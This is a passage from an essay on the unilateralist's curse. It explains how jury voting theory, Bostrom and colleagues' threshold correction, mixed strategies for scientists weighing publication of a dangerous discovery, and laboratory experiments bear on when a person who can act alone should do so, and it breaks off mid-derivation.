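Actual criminal juries differ from the model because 49 American states require a unanimous vote to acquit as well as to convict (Povilonis 2026, *Nonunanimous Acquittals*). The exception is Oregon, which accepts an acquittal by ten or eleven of twelve jurors. Elsewhere, one dissenter causes a hung jury, and the government can try the defendant again. Povilonis cites an estimate, a couple of decades old, of about 8,000 hung juries a year in American criminal trials.

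Coughlan (1999) added this possibility to the model in the thesis *Public Institutions and Private Incentives*, a chapter of which became the 2000 article *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. A juror is now pivotal in two cases, since a single vote can prevent either a unanimous conviction or a unanimous acquittal.

On a jury of twelve with 80% accuracy, a juror with an innocent signal should expect the others, if they vote sincerely, to be about four times as likely to agree on acquittal as on conviction, because the juror's own signal suggests that the defendant is innocent. Whichever verdict the others agree on is almost certainly right, and a vote against it would cause a needless mistrial. The juror should therefore vote to acquit unless a mistrial is more than four times as bad for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a juror with a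 guilty signal.

If a mistrial leads to a new trial with a new jury, Coughlan finds that sincere voting is an equilibrium exactly when each juror would follow their own signal if deciding alone. This condition fails when q is 0.9 and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, because one guilty signal raises the probability of guilt only to 80%, which isn't enough to convict. Coughlan thinks the starting probability should be higher, since American federal juries convict in more than 80% of cases. With a starting probability of 80%, one guilty signal raises the probability of guilt to 94%, and jurors can vote sincerely.

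Unanimity then produces fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals than any other rule. But only about 7% of these twelve-person juries would agree on a verdict, so an average case would need about fifteen trials. Coughlan's main results don't include the burden of those trials, which can be severe for defendants. Povilonis describes how Curtis Flowers stood trial six times for the same crime and spent two decades in prison, although no conviction stood in the end.

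Repeated trials also create new evidence. In *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, Kojima and Takagi (2010) found that when jurors know earlier juries failed to agree, voting on one's signal can't be an equilibrium under any voting rule unless signals are equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants. Suppose signals are right 90% of the time for guilty defendants and 60% for innocent ones. A jury of twelve who vote on their signals will then hang in 72% of trials of guilty defendants and almost 100% of trials of innocent ones. Each hung jury is therefore some evidence of innocence, and enough of them in a row would outweigh a new juror's guilty signal.

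In the second pivotal case, a juror can stop the other eleven from acquitting. This case has no counterpart for someone deciding whether to act alone, because nobody can stop an initiative that others have already taken. For that person, being pivotal still means that everyone else has held back.

### A straw poll

When a jury is deadlocked, an American judge may give an *Allen charge*, an instruction named after an 1896 Supreme Court case. The instruction in that case, which Povilonis quotes, told jurors in the minority to ask whether they might reasonably doubt a view that most of their colleagues rejected. These jurors don't need to imagine how the others would vote, because they already know.

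Coughlan tested how much difference even a little of this knowledge makes. The jurors take one non-binding vote, hear the count, and then vote for real, with no other discussion. As before, a single vote to acquit in the final round frees the defendant.

Suppose again that there are twelve jurors, p is 0.8, q is 0.9, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. If everyone reports their signal honestly in a straw poll, seven guilty signals against five give a 94% probability of guilt, while six against six give 50%. The jurors therefore all vote to convict if there are seven or more guilty signals, and all vote to acquit otherwise. They convict 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquit 1.9% of guilty ones, down from 65% without the straw poll. These error rates are the same as when seven votes are enough to convict, and the choice of voting rule no longer affects the result.

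No juror has a reason to lie in the first vote. A false report changes the verdict only if it moves the count across the line between six and seven, and every juror wants the line to be there. This holds even if the jurors have different standards of proof, as long as their values of q in this example are between 50% and 94%.

One straw poll is less useful when signals vary in strength, because a vote shows which way a juror leans but not how strongly. Duggan and Martinelli note that a finite number of polls could convey everything if the number of possible signals were also finite, but that finer differences in opinion are harder to share. Real jurors can explain their reasons, which may convey far more than a vote. In the Kellogg Insight article, Feddersen accepts that the voting rule wouldn't matter if discussion left jurors with no private information, and he calls the original theory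 an abstract model rather than a claim about how people reason.

Communication becomes less reliable when jurors disagree about how much proof is enough. Suppose three jurors each have a signal that is 80% accurate, and one requires a 90% probability of guilt while the other two require only 50%. Two guilty signals out of three imply an 80% probability of guilt, so the strict juror will convict only if all three signals point to guilt. A lenient juror with an innocent signal can change the verdict only when the other two have guilty signals. In that case, the lenient juror wants a conviction and can get it by falsely reporting a guilty signal. The strict juror therefore can't trust the reported number of guilty signals, even though all three jurors would agree on the verdict if they knew whether the defendant was guilty.

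## How cautious should someone be who can act alone?

Unlike jurors, who can take a straw poll, actors in a unilateralist situation often have to decide alone how strong the case for acting must be. Bostrom and colleagues call their answer the *meta-rationality model* because people who follow it allow for the limits of their own judgment. They begin with Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational people who start with the same beliefs must reach the same conclusion if their conclusions are common knowledge. The twenty states in the aerosol case don't know one another's conclusions, so the theorem can't settle the question for them. But each state can still make the pivotal correction, which gives an exact figure in a simple model.

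### The best threshold

The model adds a range of possible initiatives to the basic model's estimates and errors. Their true values, V, follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. Each actor's estimate is V plus an independent error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Actors go ahead if their estimate is above a threshold, T, which is the same for everyone. Naive actors use a threshold of 0. Bostrom and colleagues found that the threshold with the best average results is 0 for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

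To derive the figure for two actors, suppose that Ben and Carla can each act alone and that Ben's estimate is exactly T.

Error and real differences in V contribute equally to the variation in estimates, so on average half of a high estimate is error. Ben's best guess of V is therefore T/2, with a remaining variance of 1/2. Carla's estimate is V plus her own error, so Ben should also expect it to be T/2 on average. Its variance is 1/2 + 1, which gives a standard deviation of 1.22.

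If Ben is pivotal, Carla's estimate is below T, and T is 0.408T standard deviations above the value Ben expected for her estimate. Learning that a normally distributed quantity is less than *a* standard deviations above its average lowers its expected value by φ(*a*)/Φ(*a*) standard deviations, where φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a* and Φ(*a*) is the area under the curve to the left of *a*. Here *a* is 0.408T, and the standard deviation of Carla's estimate is about 1.22. A third of the variance in her estimate comes from V, so the expected value of V falls by a third as much as that of her estimate, or 0.408 φ(*a*)/Φ(*a*).

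Ben should be indifferent at the threshold, so the reduction must exactly cancel his own best guess:

T/2 = 0.408 × φ(0.408T)/Φ(0.408T)

When T is 0.54, both sides equal 0.27. Ben's own evidence suggests that the initiative is worth 0.27, and supposing that Carla holds back lowers that to zero. He should go ahead if his estimate is above T and hold back if it is below.

The same method works for larger groups, though the sums need a computer. The table gives the best threshold and its effect on two initiatives, with values of −1 and +1.

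| Number of actors | Best threshold | Naive group takes the harmful initiative | Corrected group takes the harmful initiative | Corrected group misses the good initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 96.8% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

If all twenty states used a threshold of 1.84, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 97% to 4%, and they would rarely miss a release that was equally beneficial. The thresholds are close to the average error in the highest estimate, which is 0.56 for two actors, 1.03 for four and 1.87 for twenty. So in this model, actors should require roughly as much apparent benefit as the most optimistic member of their group would see in a worthless initiative.

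Each person's restraint is weaker evidence in a larger group, because higher thresholds make restraint more common. Carla's restraint lowers the expected value by 0.27 for someone at the threshold. In a group of twenty, the other nineteen together lower it by 0.92, or about 0.05 each. *Voting to persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) shows the same pattern in advisory committees. When unanimity is required, members of a larger committee vote for a change more readily, so each vote is weaker evidence, but a unanimous vote is stronger evidence. The result requires continuous signals that meet a technical condition, as normally distributed signals do.

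### "Mine is the highest" and "nobody else acts"

Bostrom and colleagues tell actors to suppose that their own estimate is the highest. This isn't quite the same as supposing that nobody else acts. If Ben's estimate is 2 and he supposes it is the highest, he can infer only that Carla's is below 2, and he should expect the initiative to be worth 0.85. If he instead supposes that Carla would not act, her estimate must be below 0.54, and the expected value is only 0.57.

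The two suppositions still lead to the same decision. When Ben's estimate is exactly 0.54, each implies that Carla's is below 0.54, so the expected value of acting is zero under both. If Ben's estimate is higher, both values are positive, and if it is lower, both are negative. Ben needs the stricter supposition only if he wants to know how much good he would do by acting, perhaps because acting is expensive.

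Ben should worry because he has a particular estimate, say 1.2, and four equally competent people have all made lower ones. Being the most optimistic is not bad news in itself, since the chance that Ben has the highest of the five estimates is one in five whether the initiative is excellent or terrible. The formula printed in the working paper averages over every estimate the actor might have made, so it always gives this uninformative answer, although the thresholds the paper reports are correct.

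The thresholds are also correct only if everyone uses them. If the other four people are naive and hold back, all their estimates must be below zero, which is much stronger evidence against acting than four estimates below 1.13. The fifth person should then act only on an estimate above about 3.3. If the other four would never act, whatever their estimates, their inaction would provide no evidence, and the fifth person could act on any positive estimate.

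### Why nobody gains by breaking the rule

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy for a group to share, such as a threshold for acting, is always an equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by deviating alone. Fishing quotas can lack this property, as when everyone would benefit from lower quotas but each boat gains by exceeding its own. The proof covers actors who want the same outcome, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate. They have no way to assign roles, so they all use the same strategy, which may involve randomizing.

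To see why, suppose one of five actors could improve the result on average by switching to a different strategy while the others kept to the best shared one. The actors are identical, so any of them could produce the same gain by switching alone. Suppose instead that each of the five switches independently with a probability of one in a thousand. The chance that exactly one switches is about 0.5%, and in that case the group gains on average. Two or more switch about 500 times less often, and a small enough probability makes this so rare relative to a single switch that the expected gain outweighs any loss. The five would then have a shared strategy better than the best one, which is impossible.

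McLennan had already proved a similar result for voters, as Duggan and Martinelli note: the best strategy they can all share is an equilibrium.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version for all games in which the players share the same payoff. In this version, the shared strategy need only be better than others close to it, and the result holds approximately if the players' payoffs differ slightly. Actors who can't improve their common rule with small adjustments therefore have no reason to depart from it individually, even if a very different common rule would be better.

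### The regress

An actor whose estimate falls on a scale can be slightly more cautious by raising the threshold for acting a little. An actor whose evidence is only a yes or a no can't do this, and the pivotal correction then seems self-contradictory. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* illustrates this problem with the example of a group of scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus. Each must decide whether to publish the discovery, which could help people build weapons or defend against them.

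Suppose there are 15 scientists, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and the two possible mistakes are equally serious. Each scientist has a private signal that is right 75% of the time. If they are all naive, a pivotal scientist with a favourable signal can infer that the other 14 have unfavourable ones. The favourable signal cancels one of these, and the remaining 13 give odds of about 1.6 million to 1 that publication is bad, so the scientist should stay silent.

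But the others can reason in the same way. If they all stay silent whatever their signals, their silence is no evidence about the virus. The scientist then has only one favourable signal, which gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of publishing, and so should publish after all. But if everyone publishes on a favourable signal, silence becomes informative again, and so the original argument for staying silent applies again.

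When estimates lie on a scale, this back-and-forth can converge. If Carla would never act, Ben's best threshold is 0. If Carla anticipates this, her best threshold is 0.84, because Ben's choice not to act now gives her information. Ben's best reply to 0.84 is 0.41, Carla's reply to that is 0.61, and Ben's next is 0.51. The replies approach 0.54, the threshold that is the best reply to itself. With five actors, the replies keep swinging between almost 0 and more than 3, so the actors have to look directly for the threshold that is the best reply to itself.

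Scientists with yes-or-no signals have no threshold to adjust, but they can use a mixed strategy. Suppose each publishes on a favourable signal with probability a and otherwise stays silent. If publication is good, a given scientist stays silent with probability 1 − pa. If it is bad, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)a. In equilibrium, a scientist with a favourable signal who supposes that the other n − 1 are silent must be indifferent:

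[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − pa)/(1 − (1 − p)a)]^(n−1) = q/(1 − q)

Here q is the probability of a good outcome at which publishing becomes worthwhile, or 0.5 when both mistakes are equally bad. This is the jurors' indifference condition in reverse, with silence in place of a vote to convict. The solution is

a = (1 − y)/[p − (1 − p)y], where y = [q(1 − p)/((1 − q)p)]^(1/(n−1))

For 15 scientists with 75% accuracy, a is about 15%, so a scientist with a favourable signal will still usually stay silent. One person's silence therefore divides the odds in favour of publishing by only 1.08. Fourteen silences divide them by 3, which exactly cancels the scientist's own favourable signal. The regress stops because the others' silence is some evidence against publishing, but not overwhelming evidence.

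As in voting games, some equilibria are useless. If two of the scientists publish regardless of what they see, neither can prevent publication by staying silent, and nobody else's choice matters.

Scientists can decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery without holding an actual lottery. Duggan and Martinelli describe a version of the two-signal jury in which each signal comes in many varieties, all equally strong. Jurors vote one way on some varieties and the other way on the rest, which gives the same results as randomising. Scientists' favourable reports may likewise differ in details that have no bearing on the risk. Those details can take the place of a lottery if each scientist acts on only a small share of favourable reports and different scientists don't all pick the same occasions.

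The right probability also depends on the stakes. Suppose there are five scientists and a harmful publication is one and a half times as bad as a missed opportunity, which makes q 0.6. Each should then publish on 29% of favourable signals, compared with 43% when the two mistakes are equally bad. The chance of a harmful publication falls from 43% to 32%, but the chance of missing a good one rises from 14% to 29%. If a harmful publication is three times as bad as a missed opportunity, nobody has a reason to publish, because even a lone scientist would need more than one favourable signal.

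### One person deciding does better

The next table shows how often the group makes a mistake of either kind under four ways of deciding. In this example, initiatives are equally likely to be good or bad, both mistakes are equally serious, and signals are 75% accurate.

| Number of actors | Chance that a corrected actor acts on a favourable signal | Naive actors | Corrected actors | One designated actor | Majority vote |
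|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 27% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 43% | 38% | 29% | 25% | 10% |
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 30% | 25% | 2% |

In this model, the correction reduces the curse without removing it. Fifteen naive actors do hardly better than a coin toss, because they take nearly every initiative, good or bad. The correction prevents this, but only a vote makes good use of the fifteen signals. Corrected actors are still biased towards acting. Fifteen of them take 43% of harmful initiatives and miss 18% of good ones, while someone deciding alone would take only 25% of harmful ones.

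The mistakes stop increasing because each person becomes more reluctant to act as the group grows. In a very large group, the average number of people who act levels off at about 1.65 if the initiative is good and 0.55 if it is harmful. At least one person therefore acts on about 81% of good initiatives and 42% of harmful ones, and the group is wrong about 31% of the time. More accurate signals lower this figure, but a very large group using the correction is still wrong more often than one person. With 90% accuracy, the group is wrong 16% of the time and one person is wrong 10% of the time.

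*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse applies only to irrational actors, because rational ones would make the correction. The naive rule is indeed a mistake for anyone who expects the others to follow it, at least in groups of three or more. But the essay also calls corrected actors "still rather lousy" and recommends collaborating where possible, and the table supports this advice.

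Corrected actors do worse than one designated actor because they ignore some favourable signals at random. All favourable signals in this model are equally strong, so an actor can't be more cautious by acting only on the strongest ones. The signals they ignore are as likely to be right as the ones they act on.

Three actors can do better than the mixed equilibrium, in which each acts on 70% of favourable signals and the group is wrong 27% of the time. Suppose one of them, Dana, starts acting on every favourable signal. The error rate stays the same because, as Armstrong showed, a single actor who was randomising can change the probabilities without affecting the average result. But now, if Dana doesn't act, her signal must be unfavourable, which gives the other two more reason to hold back. If one of them stops acting altogether, the error rate drops to 25%. It stays there if the third stops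 too, leaving Dana to decide. Without communication, no other division of roles does better.

Emmons and colleagues proved that this weakness is common. Except in certain special cases, when the best shared strategy involves choosing at random, a group can do better by giving its members slightly different strategies. In their example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If both taxis must follow the same instructions, the best they can do is choose a destination at random, and half the time they both go to the same place. Neither taxi can improve the result by changing its plan alone, but if one always drives home and the other always drives to work, everyone gets a ride.

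Potential unilateralists have a harder time assigning roles. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to take the initiative may do so, following their own judgment. They object that the rule gives no protection if that person is biased and that people are unlikely to accept it. The rule also requires everyone to know who else could act, which the pivotal correction does not.

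Bostrom and colleagues also suggest imagining a majority vote and going ahead only if it would probably pass. This gives no correction to someone who knows only their own signal. With five actors and 75% accuracy, anyone with a favourable signal should put the chance that most of the group has one too at 78%, so they would all expect to win the vote and would all act. As Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, the rule helps people who already know that they are more optimistic than most. The pivotal correction works without that knowledge because each actor reasons from what the others must think if the choice is to matter, rather than from what they probably think.

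### When stronger evidence is possible

One designated actor loses this advantage when estimates are normally distributed. If people who always knew the true value would gain 100 points on average, one person deciding alone would gain 71. Five naive actors would gain 53, but five using the best threshold of 1.13 would gain 83. A majority vote would gain 88, and acting on the average of all five estimates would gain 91. Bostrom and colleagues describe the tallest-person rule as nearly as good as the threshold, but five people who could agree on that rule would gain 71 points with it, 12 fewer than with the threshold.

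The threshold does better because it lets actors ignore weak evidence and act on strong evidence. An estimate well above 1.13 is stronger evidence than one barely above zero, whereas all favourable yes-or-no signals are equally strong. The highest of five estimates overshoots by 1.16 on average, but this overshoot varies less than the error in a single estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 1. Once the threshold has allowed for the average overshoot, the highest estimate is therefore more reliable than the estimate of someone chosen in advance.

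This reliability increases slowly with the size of the group. Twenty actors using their best threshold would gain 89 points and a hundred would gain about 92, while a hundred who could pool their estimates would gain more than 99. The slow improvement depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. If a few evaluators sometimes misjudge wildly, a very high estimate may be one of those misjudgments.

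Research on unanimous juries supports the same conclusion. In a model where some signals are nearly conclusive, *Informative voting and condorcet jury theorems with a continuum of types* (Meirowitz, 2002) found that a group that must be unanimous does better than one person deciding alone if it is large enough, though a smaller group may not.

*Convergence results for unanimous voting* (Martinelli, 2002) showed that a large group that must decide unanimously is reliable only if its members' evidence meets the condition Milgrom found in 1979 for bidding in a single-prize auction to combine the bidders' information. The highest bid and the boldest decision to act both depend on the most optimistic person's evidence. An example in Martinelli's paper suggests that a unanimous group may approach the right answer reasonably fast.

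Bostrom and colleagues think real actors typically couldn't calculate a threshold, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of an initiative is seldom a single number that they can compare with other people's. They also doubt that different people start with the same beliefs. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that the main conclusion doesn't need identical starting beliefs, especially when signals are accurate. An actor who can't work out that the threshold is 1.13 may still realise that it should be well above zero, and higher in a group of twenty than in a group of two.

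## Do people make this correction when tested?

Results from voting and auction experiments seem to conflict on whether people make the pivotal correction. Voters in the laboratory often vote as the theory predicts, while bidders regularly fall for the winner's curse, even though the two problems have the same structure. Esponda and Vespa (2012) pointed out this puzzle in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* and designed an experiment to test the reasoning directly. Most of their participants got it wrong, even in a very simple task.

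### Votes that fit the theory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey published the first laboratory test of strategic jury voting in 2000. They put people on small juries whose members all wanted the right verdict, had equally good evidence and couldn't abstain. Esponda and Vespa report that these jurors voted against their own signals when the verdict had to be unanimous, but not when a majority was enough. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts this pattern, but the verdicts differed markedly from those of the equilibrium in which all jurors use the same strategy.

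*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) tested whether uninformed people leave a decision to those who know more. In each round, 56 Princeton students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Both jars held six white balls, plus two balls of a colour that the other jar lacked. Each student privately drew one ball from the chosen jar, with a 25% chance of getting a coloured ball, which revealed the answer. A white ball gave no information. Students could vote for either jar or abstain. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if wrong, with ties broken at random.

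When the jars are equally likely, an uninformed student should abstain because of the swing voter's curse. If the other uninformed students abstain, guessing raises the risk of a wrong decision by 9 percentage points and has no compensating benefit.

In some rounds, the experimenters added two or four computer votes, always for the first jar, to act like partisan votes. Uninformed students should then have voted for the second jar often enough to offset them. In half the sessions, the first jar was also slightly more likely to be the right one, with a probability of 5/9, so naive voters would favour it. The table shows what the uninformed students did.

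| Chance that the first jar is right | Computer votes for the first jar | Predicted votes for the second jar | Actual votes for the second jar | Actual votes for the first jar | Actual abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | under 1% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
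| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

The 91% abstention rate is weak evidence for the theory, because people with no idea which jar is right might abstain anyway. Students' response to the computer votes is better evidence. They voted for the second jar more often when more computer votes went to the first, even when the first jar was more likely to be right. If they had followed only the odds, they would have voted for the first jar or abstained.

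Uninformed participants departed from the theory most clearly when the odds favoured the first jar and there were no computer votes. In that case, they voted for the first jar a fifth of the time. Such a vote raises the group's chances by about 1 percentage point because it helps when nobody is informed, but lowers them by about 8 points because it hurts when exactly one other person is informed. Most of these mistakes occurred in one of the two sessions, and they became less common over the ten rounds.

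### What a correct vote can hide

Esponda and Vespa argue that the earlier experiments jointly tested whether people reason from being pivotal and whether they correctly anticipate how others will vote. If voters may be mistaken about each other, some belief about how the others will vote would justify almost any vote, so even correct votes don't show who is reasoning strategically.

The earlier studies also compared strategic voting with only one alternative, sincere voting, so they counted anyone who voted against their own signal as strategic. But a juror might have other reasons to do this. Under unanimity, one vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror who has never thought about what the other votes imply may vote to convict simply to avoid making the final decision. Esponda and Vespa cite Morton and Tyran's suggestion that people follow a social norm of leaving decisions to the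 better informed.

The students' response to the computer votes may have a similarly simple explanation. A group of seven has 5.25 uninformed members on average. In equilibrium, 36% of them vote for the second jar when there are two computer votes and 76% when there are four. That comes to 1.9 and 4.0 votes, almost exactly enough to cancel the computer votes. A student who thought only that somebody should cancel those votes could behave much as the theory predicts without working out what a close result would imply about the jars.

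Similar doubts apply to an election experiment by Rivas (2017), in which the signals varied in strength and one option was more likely to be right from the start. Many participants voted against their own signals, and most elections were efficient, meaning the groups generally made good use of their information.

Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, tested the limits of this ability by changing the rules of the jury game. In several variations, a large share of participants still voted as if they had made the pivotal correction, but in another, most failed to do so. Ward suggests that they may have found it hard to draw conclusions from other jurors' votes when those jurors followed a counterintuitive strategy.

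### Supposing and seeing

Esponda and Vespa removed the uncertainty about other voters by replacing them with two computers that followed a rule the participant knew. A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and one is drawn at random. The participant knows how many there are of each colour but can't see which was drawn. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each computer votes blue with a known probability, such as 50%, and otherwise votes red. The participant votes without seeing the computers' votes and earns $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's colour.

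Suppose there are eight red balls and two blue ones. Red is the sincere vote, since the ball is red 80% of the time. But the participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue, so blue is the better vote. With a 50% rule, the majority is right 95% of the time if the participant votes blue and 85% of the time if they vote red. Blue would still be better if nine of the ten balls were red.

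In this task, participants only have to notice that their vote makes no difference when the ball is red. Unlike jurors, they don't have to guess what anyone else is thinking or combine probabilities.

The full study involved 237 people at New York University, who each took part in only one version. In the main version, 118 people voted in 45 rounds with different jars and rules. The experimenters sometimes reversed the colours so that nobody could succeed by always choosing blue. Only about 10% voted correctly from the first round onwards. By the fortieth round, 19% of those who received no feedback were voting strategically, compared with 47% of those who learned the colour of the ball, the computers' votes and their own earnings after every round.

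People who discovered the right strategy hardly ever made a mistake afterwards and could explain the strategy correctly in written advice to another participant, so they probably hadn't found it by luck. Most of the others voted sincerely, voted for whichever colour the computers were more likely to choose, or mixed the two. Those who tried to match the computers considered how others would vote, but not the one case in which their own vote counted.

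Hints barely helped, even though many people knew the facts they needed to vote strategically. Esponda and Vespa asked participants how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed. Of the 76 people who were not yet voting strategically, 38 answered correctly, but only one of the 76 then began to vote strategically. They then asked whether the participant's vote could change the result if the ball was red. This time 62 of the 76 answered correctly, and five changed how they voted.

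A full written explanation had a larger effect, raising the share of strategic voters from 28% to 57% among people without feedback and from 52% to 62% among those with it. Some of this improvement was shallow. The first round afterwards was identical to the explanation's example, and about 75% of participants voted correctly in it, but many of them failed when the colours were switched.

In another version, 58 people saw the computers' votes before casting their own. The reasoning was the same, but participants who saw one red vote and one blue vote didn't have to imagine the disagreement. Esponda and Vespa tested them after 45 rounds, and 78% chose correctly, compared with about 21% of those who had voted for the same number of rounds without seeing the votes or receiving feedback.

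The same 58 people then advised a partner in another 45 rounds, in most of which the computers disagreed. Esponda and Vespa then asked them to advise somebody who had to vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21% recommended the right vote in every case. Most of the 58 couldn't draw the correct conclusion from a disagreement they had to imagine, though they could when they saw one.

This comparison also rules out the explanation that participants in the main version didn't bother to think because their votes rarely mattered. Those who could see the votes learned that disagreement was rare, since the typical participant saw only seven cases of it in the first 45 rounds. Most still voted correctly when it occurred.

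To make the pivotal correction, people must imagine the case in which their choice matters and work out what others' behaviour in that case implies. A third version of the experiment, with 61 people, suggests that imagining the case is difficult even when the others' votes carry no information. The computers' votes were now unrelated to the colour of the ball, and participants won if at least one of the three votes matched it. Under their rule, the computers never both voted blue, so at least one of them always voted red. Voting blue therefore covered both colours and guaranteed a win, but 64% of participants were still not voting blue reliably by the fortieth round.

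In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) found that between 50% and 80% of participants failed to vote optimally, depending on feedback. These results are better evidence about the pivotal correction than those of earlier voting experiments, because participants knew exactly how the other votes were determined and could not easily reach the correct answer by other reasoning. However, the other votes were cast by computers following a rule, and people may find it more natural to think about colleagues' reasons.

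### Why imagined evidence counts for less

Learning something and supposing it should lead to the same belief. If a doctor would put the chance of an illness at 60% after a positive test, then before the test the doctor should also say that a positive result would mean a 60% chance. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) tested whether people's beliefs are consistent in this way in *Contingent Belief Updating*. They separated the effect of considering evidence before it arrives from the effect of comparing several possible pieces of evidence at once.

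In a later version of the paper, Aina and colleagues report that people perceive hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones. They also find that comparing possibilities is harder when the signals are asymmetric, as when one result is much stronger evidence than the other. Someone deciding whether to act alone faces both difficulties, because they have to suppose that others have held back, and one person's restraint is usually much weaker evidence than a decision to act.

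Piermont's *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) formally models such mistakes. In the model, a person who tries to consider one hypothesis actually considers a looser one, which includes possibilities that the original rules out. Piermont applies the model to a simplified version of Esponda and Vespa's task, in which red and blue are equally likely and the participant has a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. A participant with a red signal who supposes that their vote is pivotal should conclude that the chance of red is zero. If they unwittingly include the cases in which their vote doesn't matter, they still put the chance of red at two-thirds and vote red.

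The model also covers mistakes about events that people have actually seen. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, but many people think it makes no difference. In Piermont's account, they treat the host's choice as if it meant only that the prize isn't behind the open door. They overlook that the host had to avoid the prize, which makes his choice informative about the remaining door too.

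People can make the same mistake when interpreting silence. Piermont describes a 2015 experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which sellers knew how good their product was and could reveal this to a buyer, but couldn't lie. A seller with the best product should reveal its quality. Buyers should then infer that a silent seller has something worse, which gives the seller with the second-best product a reason to speak too, and so on down to the worst. In the experiment, sellers revealed good news and withheld bad news, and buyers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

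These buyers knew the seller had stayed silent, but they still had to work out what a seller with a good product would have done. The comparable inference was much easier in Esponda and Vespa's experiment because the computers disagreed. So a scientist who knew that fourteen colleagues had kept quiet about a discovery might still learn too little from their silence.

### Bidding against a deck of cards

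Experimenters have long found that people bid too much in auctions for items with a common value. Bidders may fail to consider what winning implies about the item's value, but they may also misjudge their rivals or enjoy winning. Charness and Levin removed the rivals in a 2009 experiment, which Esponda and Vespa describe.

In one version, 50 of 100 cards are worth 20 and the other 50 are worth 119. A participant makes an offer for a randomly drawn card without knowing its value. If the offer is at least the card's value, the participant pays the offer and receives one and a half times the card's value. Otherwise nothing happens. The only sensible offers are 20 and 119.

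An offer of 20 buys only the cheap cards. It earns 10 (30 − 20) half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 5. An offer of 119 buys every card. It earns 59.5 on the valuable ones but loses 89 on the cheap ones, for an average loss of 14.75. About half the participants still offered 119.

Neglecting what a successful offer implies doesn't fully explain this overbidding. Someone who made that error would think that an offer of 20 had a good chance of buying a valuable card. They would find the offer even more attractive than it really is, and would still make the right choice. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who reasoned correctly from those who made this error but chose the right offer anyway. Esponda and Vespa designed their voting task partly to make this distinction.

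In 2010, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle had people bid in an auction against their own earlier strategies, so that participants knew how their opponent would behave. They still overbid. But this was a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and people tend to overbid in such auctions even when they know exactly what the item is worth to them. Esponda and Vespa therefore doubt that the experiment shows whether bidders can work out what winning implies.

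*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more optimistic about behaviour outside the laboratory, suggesting that at least some firms act rationally by default. Feedback may help explain this, since it more than doubled the share of strategic voters in Esponda and Vespa's main experiment. But those participants repeated nearly the same task 45 times and learned the result after every round, and about half of them still failed to vote strategically. An organisation that makes a few unusual decisions, and learns years later how they turned out, would have much less feedback to learn from.

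### When one person can act alone

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse itself. Their opening example is the horsepox genome, which one team synthesised and published although others might have refrained because of the risk of misuse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, plus three supplementary ones with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

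People generally acted too often. Many went ahead when their own information made an initiative look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. This is close to what a naive actor does. The range of participants matters because one might hope that judges or policymakers would be used to allowing for the limits of their own judgment.

Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, simulated the game from the fifth experiment on a computer. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box B if at least one member chooses it, and otherwise opens box A. Each member gets a private signal pointing to one of the boxes and knows how accurate that signal is. Accuracies are evenly distributed from 51% to 100%. Members decide in advance how accurate a signal for B must be before they will act on it.

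Opening B is the initiative, so we can calculate the best threshold with the pivotal correction. To keep the formulas simple, suppose accuracy can take any value between 50% and 100%. If the reward is in A, a member with a threshold of t wrongly chooses B with probability (1 − t)². If it is in B, they correctly choose it with probability 1 − t². Each member who holds back therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by t/(2 − t). In a group of n, a member whose signal is exactly at the threshold should be indifferent if nobody else acts:

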